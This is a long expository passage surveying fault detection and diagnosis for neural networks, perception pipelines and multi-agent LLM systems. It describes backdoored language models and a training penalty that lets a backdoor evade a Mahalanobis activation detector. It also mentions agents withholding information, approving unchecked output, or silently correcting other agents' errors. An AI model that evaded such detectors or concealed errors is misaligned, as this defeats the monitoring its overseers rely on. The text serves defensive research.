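False alarms soon outnumber real ones when abnormal inputs are rare. Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention setting the threshold so that 5% of the trusted examples exceed it. If 100 of 100,000 new inputs were abnormal, a detector with this threshold that caught 90 of them would also flag about 5,000 normal inputs, so only about one alarm in 57 would be real.

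Sorting alarms into groups can make them easier to investigate. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues mapped the correlations between inputs to one image classifier, normal images, images with a trigger, images from another dataset and images with small deliberate distortions fell into separate groups. In a language model with two backdoors, the inputs for each backdoor also formed their own group. An engineer could examine a few inputs from a group and treat the rest the same way. The grouping shows that two alarms have a common cause, but not where in the network it is.

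### Contaminated trusted sets

Abnormal examples in the trusted set make similar inputs look normal. In the two-unit example, if 5% of the trusted inputs had produced activations of 12 and 8, the averages would shift slightly and the correlation would weaken. The distance of a new input with these activations would then fall from 6.3 to about 3.6. This is below the threshold of 4, so the input would no longer raise an alarm.

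Lyons Keenan and colleagues deliberately contaminated their trusted set. When 5% of the images contained the trigger the detector was supposed to catch, the AUROC of the basic score fell from 0.984 to 0.931. The AUROC of a variant that compares each input with the best-matching class fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878. Adding images with a different trigger made almost no difference, since those images depend on other weights.

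The problem is worse when the network makes the same mistake throughout the trusted set. If every trusted photograph of a bear has snow in it, relying on snow is the normal way to recognise a bear. The network then processes a husky in the snow as it would a bear and labels it a bear, so there is nothing unusual for a detector to flag. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore require a trusted set in which both the processing and the outputs are trustworthy. Developers can check the outputs by looking at them, but to check the processing they would need the knowledge that the detector is supposed to replace.

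### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who trains the network can also train it to evade a particular detector. For the disguised backdoor in the table above, the researchers added a training penalty that grew with the Mahalanobis distance of the activations for triggered inputs. This pushed those activations towards the normal range while the network kept giving the unwanted reply. The Mahalanobis detector then scored only 0.660, though another activation method still reached 0.910.

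The weight-shift method scored 1.000 on this model, but the penalty had not targeted that method. An attacker who knew about it might instead penalise low correlations, to try to make the loss on triggered inputs rise and fall with the loss on ordinary ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not test this. Their theory suggests that such a backdoor would be more likely to harm normal performance, because it would share the important weights with normal inputs.

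### Ranking units by suspicion

After an alarm, a developer still has to find the defect. In ordinary programs, software engineers can rank each line of code by how often it runs in failed tests compared with passed ones. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) describes how a tool called DeepFault applies this method to neural networks. DeepFault treats a unit as having run if its activation exceeds a chosen threshold, and a misclassified input as a failed test.

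Two of the usual formulas for suspiciousness are

Tarantula = *F* / (*F* + *P*)

Ochiai = *n* / √(all failed tests × all tests in which the unit was active)

where *F* is the share of failed tests in which the unit was active, *P* is the same share for passed tests, and *n* is the number of failed tests in which it was active. Suppose a network gets 10 of 100 images wrong. One unit is active for 8 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones. Its Tarantula score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89, and its Ochiai score is 8 / √(10 × 17), or about 0.61. A unit that is active for every image scores only 0.5 and 0.32.

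A high score shows that a unit is active when the system fails, but the unit need not be at fault. In the bear detector, a unit that responds to snow would be active for every misclassified husky. It may recognise snow correctly, and the mistake may lie in the weight that a later layer gives to snow. The formulas also overlook units that fail by staying inactive, because a unit that is active in none of the failed tests gets a score of zero.

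### Following paths through the layers

Hashemifar and colleagues argue that a problem in one unit affects everything downstream, so they look for suspicious paths instead of single units. They first work out which units mattered for an answer, using *layer-wise relevance propagation*. This method divides the output score among the units of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed. If the score is 10, a unit with activation 2 and weight 3 contributed 6 and receives a relevance of 6, and a unit with activation 4 and weight 1 receives the other 4. The method then divides each unit's relevance among the units one layer further back in the same way, and repeats this until it reaches the input.

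The suspiciousness formulas then identify the most suspect of the relevant units in each layer, and these units together form a path. To test a path, a program alters an image step by step to activate the path's units in order, keeping the earlier units active as it activates the later ones. If the path is a weak point, the network should often misclassify the altered image.

With this procedure, Hashemifar and colleagues report a "fault detection rate" of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. The rate was 60.61% when the program did not activate the units in order. These figures come mainly from classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs. Ordinary misclassification is a functional failure, and these classifiers have no list of the units responsible for it, so a high detection rate doesn't show that the method found those units. An image built to activate chosen units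 strongly may also fool a network whose units are all working as well as they can.

### Numbers that break during training

Some defects cause numerical errors during training. A tool called DeepLocalize detects these errors by checking the network's values for infinities and NaN ("not a number"), which a computer returns for undefined results such as infinity minus infinity. Once a NaN appears in one layer, it usually spreads to all the later ones, so the earliest affected layer is a good place to start looking for the defect.

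Here the nominal model does not depend on the network's behaviour, because an activation should always be a finite number. But this rule is very weak, and would accept −6 for the inputs 4 and 9 in the two-unit network that was supposed to add them.

The layer where numerical errors appear is often not the part that needs repair. According to Hashemifar and colleagues, values can explode because the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights) is too high, the starting weights are unsuitable or the input data is bad. The learning rate applies to the whole network, so the layer that fails first may only be the most sensitive one. DeepLocalize thus looks for symptoms of programming errors and training defects. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) surveys debugging tools and credits DeepLocalize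 with detecting only infinite and NaN values, and many defects produce neither.

### Programming errors in transformers

One such defect occurred in Diffusers, a widely used software library. To save time, a function merged three groups of weights in each attention layer into one, but it left the originals in place. Developers who then trained the model further were adjusting the originals, which no longer affected the output. The program ran without errors and all the numbers stayed finite.

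Jahan and colleagues built a tool called DEFault++ to find defects of this kind. It determines in turn whether a training run is faulty, which component is affected, and the cause within that component. They created examples with known faults by inserting one fault at a time into seven small transformers of 66 to 125 million weights and training each of them further on standard tasks. The faults cover 12 categories and 45 causes. Some set a group of attention weights to zero, let the model see words it is supposed to predict, or shift the position of stored results by one. Most are programming errors, but a few, such as an unsuitable limit on the size of weight updates, are better described as training defects.

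The benchmark includes a fault only if it measurably changed the model's performance. Each faulty run was paired with a healthy run that had the same random starting conditions, with five pairs per fault. Performance had to differ in the expected direction in all five pairs, which would happen by chance with a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. In models that generate text, only 55% of the faults passed this test. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the subtlest faults, although the tool was built to find faults without visible symptoms.

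DEFault++ summarises every run in 1,600 or more measurements, such as how widely attention is spread, how much of it goes to empty positions, and how fast each group of weights is changing. A neural network then combines them with the help of a graph that shows which component feeds which. The results are *F1 scores*, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults found:

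| Question | Models that classify text | Models that generate text |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a fault? | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Which component? | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Which cause? | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The best of four older tools, which use only general signs such as the loss and update size, scored 0.57 and 0.70 on the first question.

Half of the runs in the benchmark are faulty, so the detector's alarms are more reliable there than they would be if faults were rarer. For the classifying models, the published figures imply that about 21% of healthy runs set off an alarm. If only 5 runs in 100 were faulty, DEFault++ would find about four of them and raise about 20 false alarms.

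Knowing the structure helped more with locating faults than with detecting them. Without the graph, the score for classification models fell from 0.83 to 0.78 on detection and from 0.85 to 0.74 on location. A graph with the same number of connections in the wrong places gave 0.77 on location, so most of the benefit came from having the right connections. Faults in the feed-forward layers of text-generating models were still hard to locate, with a score of 0.72, probably because their effects show up in later components.

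Jahan and colleagues also collected 20 real faults from public software projects and reproduced 11 of them. DEFault++ detected eight and named the right component for all eight, but found the right cause for only four. In one of the three misses, the program crashed before the tool could take any measurements. Another missed fault appeared only while the model was generating text, which the tool does not follow step by step. The Diffusers fault was among the four for which the tool found both the component and the cause, because the weights that actually produced the output were hardly changing. Jahan and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the repaired versions of these programs.

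Finding the faulty component can be enough to help people choose the right repair, even when the diagnosed cause is wrong. In a study with 21 people, most of them students or research assistants, participants chose the right repair in 57% of cases without the tool DEFault++ and 83% with it. In three of the four cases they saw, DEFault++ had identified the right component but the wrong cause.

### Answers to compare with

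Jahan and colleagues could score their tool on real faults because programmers had already repaired them, and each repair showed where the defect was. When a network misclassifies a husky, there is no such repair to check against. Retraining the bear detector on more varied photographs might fix the problem, but it would change weights throughout the network, and most of those changes might have nothing to do with snow.

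A backdoor could show where a fault is if the researchers kept a copy of the network from before they inserted it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a network of 12,500 weights on normal images, trained it again with the trigger, and subtracted the old weights from the new. The difference contains the inserted fault, along with anything else the second round of training changed. It was spread over many directions, most of which hardly affected how the network processed normal images. A method that ranks single units could be tested against this difference, but the correct answer would probably be a pattern across many weights.

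## Consistency tests between learned modules

In a self-driving car, the camera and the lidar often cover the same stretch of road. If the module that processes camera images reports a pedestrian there and the module that processes lidar data does not, at least one of them is wrong. An engineer can tell this without inspecting either network or knowing what was on the road, because each module's output serves as the expected value for the other's.

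Antonante and colleagues developed such comparisons into a general method for diagnosing faults. They treat each module as a black box, so the method applies to both neural networks and conventional programs.

### Failure modes, tests and scopes

The designers first list the *failure modes*, which are the ways each module and each output can go wrong. A camera module might receive an image unlike any in its training data. Its list of obstacles might then omit, misplace or mislabel one. These are functional failures, since the code runs correctly. The method assumes the designers know the possible failure modes, although they can add an "unknown" mode to any part.

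A *diagnostic test* examines one or more outputs and either passes or fails. Its *scope* is the set of failure modes it checks for. A test that compares the obstacles detected by camera with those detected by lidar has failure modes of both outputs in its scope. Other tests use the output of only one module. One such test checks that a module's estimate of the car's movement between two lidar scans is physically possible. Another checks that when a classifier labels an object as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it still does so with a probability above 0.6 in the next five frames.

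A *diagnostic graph* connects each test to the failure modes in its scope. It also contains relations that no test measures, such as the rule that a module has a fault if its output is wrong. The graph serves the same purpose as the table of fault signatures for the A–B machine, but the scopes come from the designers' understanding of the tests, not from equations.

### The smallest set of faults

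The earlier pipeline has a lidar detector, a camera detector and a fusion module. One test compares the outputs of the two detectors, and another compares the camera detector's output with the fusion module's. For simplicity, we treat each module and its output as one part and assume that a test fails if there is any fault in its scope.

If both tests fail, five combinations of faults fit the results: the camera alone, the camera with the lidar, the camera with the fusion module, the lidar with the fusion module, or all three. Antonante and colleagues choose the smallest combination, which is the camera alone. In their notation, each failure mode *f* is 1 if it is active and 0 if it is not, and a program solves the problem

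minimise *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*n, subject to the test results and the known relations

When only failed tests count as evidence, the solution is a hitting set with as few members as possible. Finding it can take very long in the worst case, but a perception system has only tens to hundreds of failure modes, and the search usually takes a few milliseconds.

The smallest explanation can be wrong. If the lidar and fusion modules are both wrong and the camera is right, the two tests fail as they would if only the camera were wrong, so the program identifies the camera as faulty.

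### Tests that can miss a fault

A comparison can also pass when both outputs contain the same error. Antonante and colleagues define three kinds of test according to how much one can rely on a pass:

| Faults in the scope | OR test | Weak-OR test | Weaker-OR test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | passes | passes | passes |
| Some, but not all | fails | fails | passes or fails |
| All | fails | passes or fails | passes or fails |

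(The equation printed for the Weak-OR test appears to have pass and fail swapped, so the table follows the explanation in the text.)

None of these tests ever raises a false alarm, which is unrealistic. The *noisy-OR* model allows for both false alarms and missed faults by giving each part in the scope its own chance of setting off the test. A test passes only if no part sets it off:

P(pass) = product over all parts in the scope of (1 − *d*) if the part is faulty, or (1 − *a*) if it is healthy

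Here *d* is the probability that the test detects a fault in that part, and *a* is the probability that the part causes a false alarm. Suppose *d* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.05 for both parts of a comparison. The test then fails with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975 if both parts are healthy, 1 − 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.905 if one is faulty, and 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 if both are faulty.

To diagnose a system, Antonante and colleagues use a *factor graph* to combine these probabilities with the probability of each fault, and a program then looks for the most likely combination of faults. Suppose each part of the three-module pipeline is faulty in 5% of cases, independently of the others. If both tests fail, there is a 62% probability that only the camera is faulty and a 14% probability that nothing is wrong. If only the lidar–camera test fails, the most likely explanation is a false alarm (64%), followed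 by a fault in the lidar alone (31%). The search for the smallest set of faults would have reported a fault in both situations.

### How many faults the tests can identify

A system is *t-diagnosable* if its test results always identify the faulty parts correctly, provided that no more than *t* are faulty. In *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022), Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues trace the idea to a 1967 model by Preparata, Metze and Chien in which computers test one another. A healthy computer always reports the true state of the one it tests, while a faulty computer may report anything.

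In 1974, Hakimi and Amin proved two conditions that such a system must meet. It needs at least 2*t* + 1 units:

*n* ≥ 2*t* + 1

and at least *t* others must test each unit. To see why four units are not enough for two faults, suppose that two healthy units report each other as healthy and the other two as faulty. The faulty pair can return exactly the mirror image of these reports, so the results do not show which pair is healthy. A fifth unit, which must be healthy if only two are faulty, breaks the tie.

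A system can have enough units to identify a given number of faults but too few tests. Duarte and colleagues show a five-unit system that can identify only one fault, although five units would be enough for two. In a ring where each unit tests only the next, for instance, every unit has one tester instead of the two required to identify two faults.

Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020) applied this theory to perception modules in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*. The computers in the original theory all perform the same calculation, while a camera detector and a lidar detector do different work and their views only partly overlap. *The g-good neighbor conditional diagnosability of locally exchanged twisted cubes* (2018) describes a later variant that is a closer parallel to perception modules. It compares the responses of two neighbouring processors to the same input.

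Weak-OR tests that each compare two parts have similar conditions on the number of parts and the number of tests, plus a condition on how the tests connect the parts. For example, six modules could be split into two groups of three, with each module compared only with the other two in its group. This arrangement has enough modules and enough tests per module to identify two faults. But if two modules in one group make the same mistake, the test results are the same as if only the third module were wrong. The other group's tests can't distinguish these cases because no test connects the two groups.

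### Experiments with a simulated car

Antonante and colleagues tried their methods on Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving system, in a driving simulator. They monitored four modules, three that detect obstacles by lidar, camera and radar and one that fuses the results. Each module's output had three failure modes: a missed or falsely detected obstacle, a position error of more than 2.5 metres, and a wrong label. Each module also had one failure mode of its own, for a total of 16. Every pair of outputs had one test for each of the three output failure modes, or 18 tests in all.

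The tests were simple. For example, the test for missed or nonexistent obstacles only compared the number of obstacles each sensor detected in the area both covered. If a camera module missed a pedestrian and reported a nonexistent traffic cone, the counts would match and the test would pass.

The system can identify any five active failure modes with OR tests, any three with Weak-OR tests, and none with Weaker-OR tests. The Weak-OR limit is three because two different sets of four failure modes can produce the same test results. If the lidar and camera outputs both miss an obstacle that radar and fusion report, the Weak-OR test between lidar and camera may pass. The test results would be the same if radar and fusion both reported an obstacle that did not exist. Each explanation involves two outputs and two modules, so each requires four failure modes. OR tests would distinguish the two explanations,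 because the lidar–camera test would have to fail if both outputs were wrong. With Weaker-OR tests, even a single fault may leave every test passing. Antonante and colleagues used the Weaker-OR model in their experiments with the smallest-set method, so the guarantee did not apply.

The simulated car drove through ten difficult scenarios, including an overturned truck, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and two turkeys on the road. The tests ran every 0.3 seconds, and the simulator supplied the true positions of all obstacles. This gave 1,650 sets of test results, of which 1,320 were used for training and 165 for the final evaluation.

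For comparison, one simple method treats everything in the scope of a failed test as faulty. Another ranks the modules by reliability, with radar first and the camera last, and treats the less reliable of the two modules in a failed test as faulty. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. GraphSAGE is a neural network that learns to interpret the diagnostic graph.

| Method | Which outputs are wrong? | Which modules are faulty? | Is there any fault? |
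|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.72 | 83.03 | 76.67 |
| GraphSAGE | 96.46 | 81.97 | 76.67 |
| Reliability ranking | 94.65 | 85.61 | 89.09 |
| Smallest set of faults | 93.69 | 83.18 | 89.09 |
| Everything in the scope | 89.09 | 72.12 | 89.09 |

The percentages for the outputs are high partly because most failure modes are inactive most of the time. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that only 146 of the 1,980 output verdicts in the evaluation concerned an active failure mode, so a monitor that never reported a fault would have been right 92.6% of the time. The factor graph found 98 of the 146 faults and raised 17 false alarms. The smallest-set method was barely more accurate than a monitor that never reports a fault because, according to Antonante and colleagues, it ignores tests that passed.

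Faulty modules were harder to locate than wrong outputs, because most of the tests check outputs and give only indirect evidence of a module's state. The simple reliability ranking located faulty modules best.

The factor graph was the best method for isolating faults, but the three methods that report a fault as soon as any test fails were better at detecting them. They were right 89% of the time about whether there was a fault. The factor graph did worse because it can treat a lone failed test as a false alarm, as it would in the three-module pipeline. An operator could therefore treat any failed test as a reason for caution and use the factor graph to decide which output to distrust.

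Combining two consecutive moments in one graph raised the best precision for outputs from about 90% to 97%. It changed the factor graph's accuracy little but lowered the accuracy of the smallest-set method. All but one of the methods took less than 4 milliseconds per set of results.

Antonante and colleagues also derive a limit on how many errors to expect on new data. The limit is the measured number of errors plus a sampling correction. This correction is the one Lee and colleagues use for extracted modules, multiplied by the number of failure modes because each set of verdicts can contain that many errors. The factor graph made about 1.1 errors per set of 16 verdicts. For 165 samples and a probability of 95%, the correction is 1.7, so the limit would be about 2.8 errors per set. But the formula requires independent samples, and samples taken 0.3 seconds apart on the same drive can be almost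 identical.

### A deer that two modules missed

In a scenario not included in the monitor's training, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected the deer but the camera module did not, so a test failed and the factor graph correctly identified the camera output as wrong. The first alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten more runs at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

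However, the alarm stopped for a few metres when the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar module also missed the deer, so the camera and lidar outputs both showed a clear road and the test between them passed. Antonante and colleagues suggest improving the test to account for the fact that an obstacle is unlikely to have disappeared just because it has left one sensor's view.

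Similar training data can make such agreement common. Recall the network that should give a positive output when *x*₁ + *x*₂ exceeds 10, but whose training examples all had *x*₂ close to zero. Two developers might train different networks on those examples and obtain

*y* = max(0, *x*₁) − 10

*y* = 2*x*₁ − 20

Both networks fit the training data. For the inputs 4 and 9, they return −6 and −12, so their outputs agree in sign, although the sum is 13 and not negative. The networks have different designs and different weights, but both could fit the examples without using *x*₂. Likewise, two separately designed camera modules may both miss an overturned truck if all the trucks in their training images were upright.

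Shared errors also make modules look more reliable than they are. Suppose two classifiers are each wrong about 5% of objects, and that whenever both are wrong they give the same wrong label. The table compares independent errors with errors that mostly coincide:

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both are wrong | 0.25% | 4% |
| At least one is wrong | 9.75% | 6% |
| The classifiers disagree | 9.5% | 2% |
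| Share of cases with an error that the test catches | 97% | 33% |

The pair of classifiers with shared errors agrees on 98% of objects and the independent pair on 90.5%, although each classifier is equally accurate in both cases. A developer who chose between the pairs by their agreement would pick the one whose errors are harder to detect.

The noisy-OR formula does not capture this effect. It assumes that two faults are more likely to trigger a test than one, with a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.905 in the earlier example. If the faults produce the same wrong answer, the true probability may be close to zero. A factor graph can use a different formula for such a test, but someone has to know or measure how often the modules make the same mistake.

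### When the majority is wrong

A third module helps only if its errors differ from those of the other two. Suppose the camera module mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and the fusion module copies the mistake. The consistency test between camera and fusion passes, while the lidar module's output conflicts with both. The explanation with the fewest faults is that only the lidar module has failed, but it is the only one that is right. This explanation treats the fusion module's output as independent confirmation, although the copy adds no information about the road.

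A diagnostic graph can allow for this by including the probability that a camera error passes into the fused output. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) handles such dependencies more simply in automated shuttles. If a component is in an error state, the program marks the components that depend on it as "ignore", so that a sensor fault does not also count as a fault in perception and localization. In one scenario, the localization group still briefly showed its own error because one of its monitors reacted faster than the others. A separate fault in an ignored component could also go unnoticed until the first fault is repaired.

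Using different training data, designs and software tools can reduce shared errors. The University of York's *Mitigating potential deviations* recommends such diversity for autonomous vehicles, but warns that "independence of failures should not be assumed" and advises measuring the correlation between failures where possible. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* says that varying the data or design of conventional software typically provides limited independence. A sensor that works on a different physical principle may help more, as the radar did with the deer, but only while it covers the same part of the road.

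### Moving the robot to separate two explanations

Extra sensors are expensive, and a small spacecraft may have room for only one camera. In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) therefore predict the result of a test under each possible fault and compare these predictions with the actual result. They base the predictions on experiments in which they deliberately create each fault.

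One such test counts the distinctive points in a camera image that a robot can use to find its position. A low count may mean that the camera is damaged or that it is facing a blank surface. If the robot turns towards a surface with plenty of visible detail, the count should rise unless the camera is damaged.

Han and colleagues' program chooses these movements automatically. It searches for a movement after which the likely faults would produce clearly different test results, and it penalises movements that take the robot too far from its planned path. They demonstrate the method on a simulated space robot that navigates by camera. The robot changes its orientation to tell sensor damage apart from moving scenes and poor viewing conditions.

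The approach replaces a second sensor with a model of how each fault affects the tests, so an incorrect or missing fault model can lead to the wrong diagnosis. It also assumes that only one fault is active at a time. Antonante and colleagues allow several simultaneous faults, but their method needs enough overlapping modules to tell the faults apart.

### Comparing a module with its own earlier answer

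Developers can also compare a module with itself by changing an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checking whether the new output is as expected. Software testers call the expected relation between the inputs and their outputs a *metamorphic relation*. For example, swapping the inputs of the two-unit network must not change the sign of its output, and adding artificial fog to a photograph should not change the speed limit a module reads from it from 50 to 80.

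Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, use these relations to look for weak modules in a pipeline. Their main example is a camera system for a railway maintenance vehicle. One network detects objects, and if it finds a speed sign or a signal, it passes that part of the image to one of five classifiers, which reads it.

SETA first runs the pipeline on an original image and records an *execution trace*, which shows which modules ran and what each received and returned. It then repeats the run on an altered image and compares the two traces. A classifier must return the same label in both runs. The detector must meet several conditions:

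- It must not report any new objects.
- Each object it still reports must keep its label.
- The old and new boxes around an object must overlap by more than 90%, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover.
- It must not call any classifier that it did not call for the original image.

The overlap rule is strict. If a box 100 pixels wide moves sideways by 5 pixels, the overlap is 95/105, or about 90.5%, and the detector passes, but a 6-pixel move reduces the overlap to 94/106, or about 88.7%, and the detector fails. However, a detector that misses every object in the fog still passes under these rules, because it reports nothing new and has no boxes to compare.

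SETA counts a run as a system failure if any module breaks its relation, even if the final output is unaffected. Each module then receives a *failure contribution* score:

contribution = failed runs in which the module broke its relation / all failed runs

Suppose 100 runs fail, and the detector violates its relation in 80 of them and the sign classifier in 40. Their contributions are 0.8 and 0.4. Dividing each by the total of 1.2 gives attribution scores of 0.67 and 0.33.

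None of this requires labelled data, so developers can run many tests with little effort. But SETA checks each answer against the module's original answer, not against the truth. A classifier therefore passes if it reads a 50 sign as 80 both with and without fog, and fails if it misreads the sign in the original image but reads it correctly in the fog.

### What SETA's scores can show

Chowdhury and D'Souza tested the railway system on images with artificial snow, fog, blur and other disturbances. Only two of the five classifiers were active in these tests. Here are some of the published attribution scores:

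| Disturbance | Object detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

By definition, the scores in each row should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.25 for shot noise and 1.05 for brightness. They are therefore not the attribution scores the formula describes, and relying only on their order is safer. The detector has the highest score for all ten published disturbances. It also runs on every image and has more conditions to meet than the classifiers, so it has more opportunities to fail.

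In a second experiment, three image classifiers ran in parallel without sharing results. SETA estimated each one's accuracy from how often its answers changed on altered images. The estimates were 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points too high. Chowdhury and D'Souza's own small network had the lowest estimate, 81.33% against 81.74% for a standard network called VGG16. But VGG16 was actually slightly less accurate, at 79.84% against 80.00%. The estimates were roughly right but not precise enough to show which of two similar modules was weaker.

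A third experiment tested programs that read text in photographs. The output stayed within two character changes of the original in about 61% of cases on average. This measures how robust a program is, but does not test whether SETA can find the faulty module in a pipeline. That would require inserting known faults into individual modules and checking whether the scores identified them, which none of the three experiments did.

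An error that passes from one module to the next can also distort the scores. If fog makes the detector shift the box around a speed sign, the classifier receives a badly cropped image and may misread it. Both modules then break their relations and both scores rise, even if the classifier would have read the sign correctly with a good crop. The trace shows that the detector failed first, but Chowdhury and D'Souza point out that the first visible failure may result from an earlier error that no relation covers.

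The algorithm also adds to a module's score in a failed run if the module was active for only one of the two images. Suppose the detector misses a speed sign in the fog and therefore doesn't call the classifier. If another module breaks its relation in the same run, the classifier's score rises because it did not run, although the detector made the mistake.

Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the attribution is "correlational, not causal" and suggest adding experiments that intervene in the pipeline. In the fog example, a developer could give the classifier the foggy image with the original box. A correct reading of the sign would mean that the shifted box caused the error, while another misreading would mean that the classifier itself is sensitive to fog.

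## Tracing failures in systems of language-model agents

A system of language-model agents looks easier to divide than a single network, because each agent has its own role and a person can read the messages between them. A log also records every message, tool call and result in order, so an engineer can look up, for example, what the planning agent sent to the search agent.

However, the log contains no predictions to compare those messages with. Unlike a list of obstacles, a message such as "I checked the supplier's prices and they look fine" has no fixed format that a program could compare automatically. It may be true, incomplete or invented, and checking it can take as much work as the original task. Agents also choose each step as they go, so step 12 may be a search in one run and a calculation in another, and nobody can specify in advance what it should return.

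Errors also tend to surface late. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts agents with traditional programs, which stop with an error message at the point of failure. An agent can make a bad decision early and keep producing fluent output, with consequences that appear only many steps later. Meanwhile, other agents may correct the error, repeat it or build on it. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a user who tells a workplace support chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the user's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply to someone in crisis. A passing complaint ends as a formal report, though perhaps no component did anything unusual for its own task. An agent can also hide another agent's mistake by correcting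 it without reporting it, much as backup attention heads hide damage inside a network.

Finally, a log shows the order of events but not which events depended on which. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) notes that ordinary logs lose the flow of information. If the same figure appears in steps 3 and 6 and an agent uses it in step 9, the log may not show where the agent got it.

### The step whose correction saves the run

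*Failure attribution* means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Without a description of what each step should have returned, researchers define responsibility by what would have happened otherwise. *ReCast* (2026) states the idea formally: keep everything before step *t* as it was, replace the action at step *t* with a corrected one, and let the agents continue from there. The responsible step is then

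*t** = the smallest *t* at which a correction turns failure into success

Suppose an office asks a team of agents to submit a budget request for 40 chairs. A chair costs €60, so the request should be for €2,400.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | asks for the price of a chair |
| 2 | Searcher | reports €50, from last year's price list |
| 3 | Calculator | multiplies by 40 and gets €2,000 |
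| 4 | Reviewer | should check the price with the supplier, but approves without checking |
| 5 | Planner | submits a request for €2,000, which nobody can change afterwards |

This run would have succeeded if either the searcher had reported €60 in step 2 or the reviewer had checked the price in step 4 and sent the calculation back. Under the definition, step 2 is at fault because it comes first. But the office might gain more from fixing the reviewer, which would then catch other agents' mistakes too.

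Which step is responsible also depends on what counts as a correction. If the planner had asked for this year's price in step 1, the searcher might have found it, and step 1 would be responsible. But replacing the planner's opening message with the finished answer would make almost any run succeed, so a correction has to be something the agent should have done at that point with the information it had. Judging this requires the missing description of healthy behaviour. The two-unit network had the same problem, since changing either unit gave the right output.

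Some failures have no responsible step in this sense. Suppose the searcher uses the old price and the calculator also leaves out a delivery charge. Correcting only one mistake still gives the wrong total. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such interactions with *Shapley values*, which average each step's contribution over every possible order of corrections. In the table's example, correcting either step 2 or step 4 saves the run, and correcting the other as well adds nothing, so each step gets a share of ½. With the old price and the missing charge, the run is saved only by the second correction, whichever step it fixes, so each step again gets ½. Because the shares are the same whether the run needs one repair or both, an engineer must also check what each correction achieves alone to tell the cases apart.

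### Asking a model to read the log

Zhang and colleagues turned failure attribution into a benchmark, Who&When, in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, 126 from teams of agents that an algorithm had put together and 58 from a team that people had designed. Human annotators read each log and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, discussing doubtful cases until they agreed. Zhang and colleagues then asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to find the same agent and step in three ways:

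- All at once: the model reads the whole log and gives its answer.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers decisive.
- Binary search: the model says which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on.

The main result was 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% in identifying the step. The agent is easier to guess because a run has far fewer agents than steps. Reading the whole run at once worked best for identifying the agent, while reading it step by step was better for identifying the step. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 were also not reliable enough for practical use.

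Specialised methods have since improved on this. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on failures whose cause was known from replaying runs or inserting errors. The model outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the best published step accuracies are now 52% for the algorithm-made teams and 28% for the hand-designed team.

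Inserting errors avoids disputes over the labels. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to the benchmark, replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen point and then introduces an error. The resulting dataset has 12,326 failed runs in which the fault's starting point is known. However, the errors that agents make on their own may be subtler than inserted ones. It can also still make sense to repair a later agent that should have caught the inserted error.

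*AgentRx* (2026) supplies part of the missing specification by checking a run against explicit constraints. A constraint might require an agent to look up an order before refunding it. Each violation is linked to a particular stretch of the log, which a language model then uses to locate the decisive step. For steps that a constraint covers, this is closer to a residual than a model's overall impression would be.

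### Many errors in one run

Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified failures by kind rather than by where they start. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specification or design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The modes include ignoring the task's instructions, withholding information from another agent, stopping too early and approving wrong output (*Think Locally, Explain Globally*, 2026). Their collection has more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks for building agent teams, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the study also tried clearer role definitions and better coordination, but these were not sufficient by themselves.

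A failure mode can suggest a remedy without showing where the failure began. We would classify the failure in the budget request as incorrect checking if we blamed the reviewer, but differently if we blamed the searcher. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because the causes often interact.

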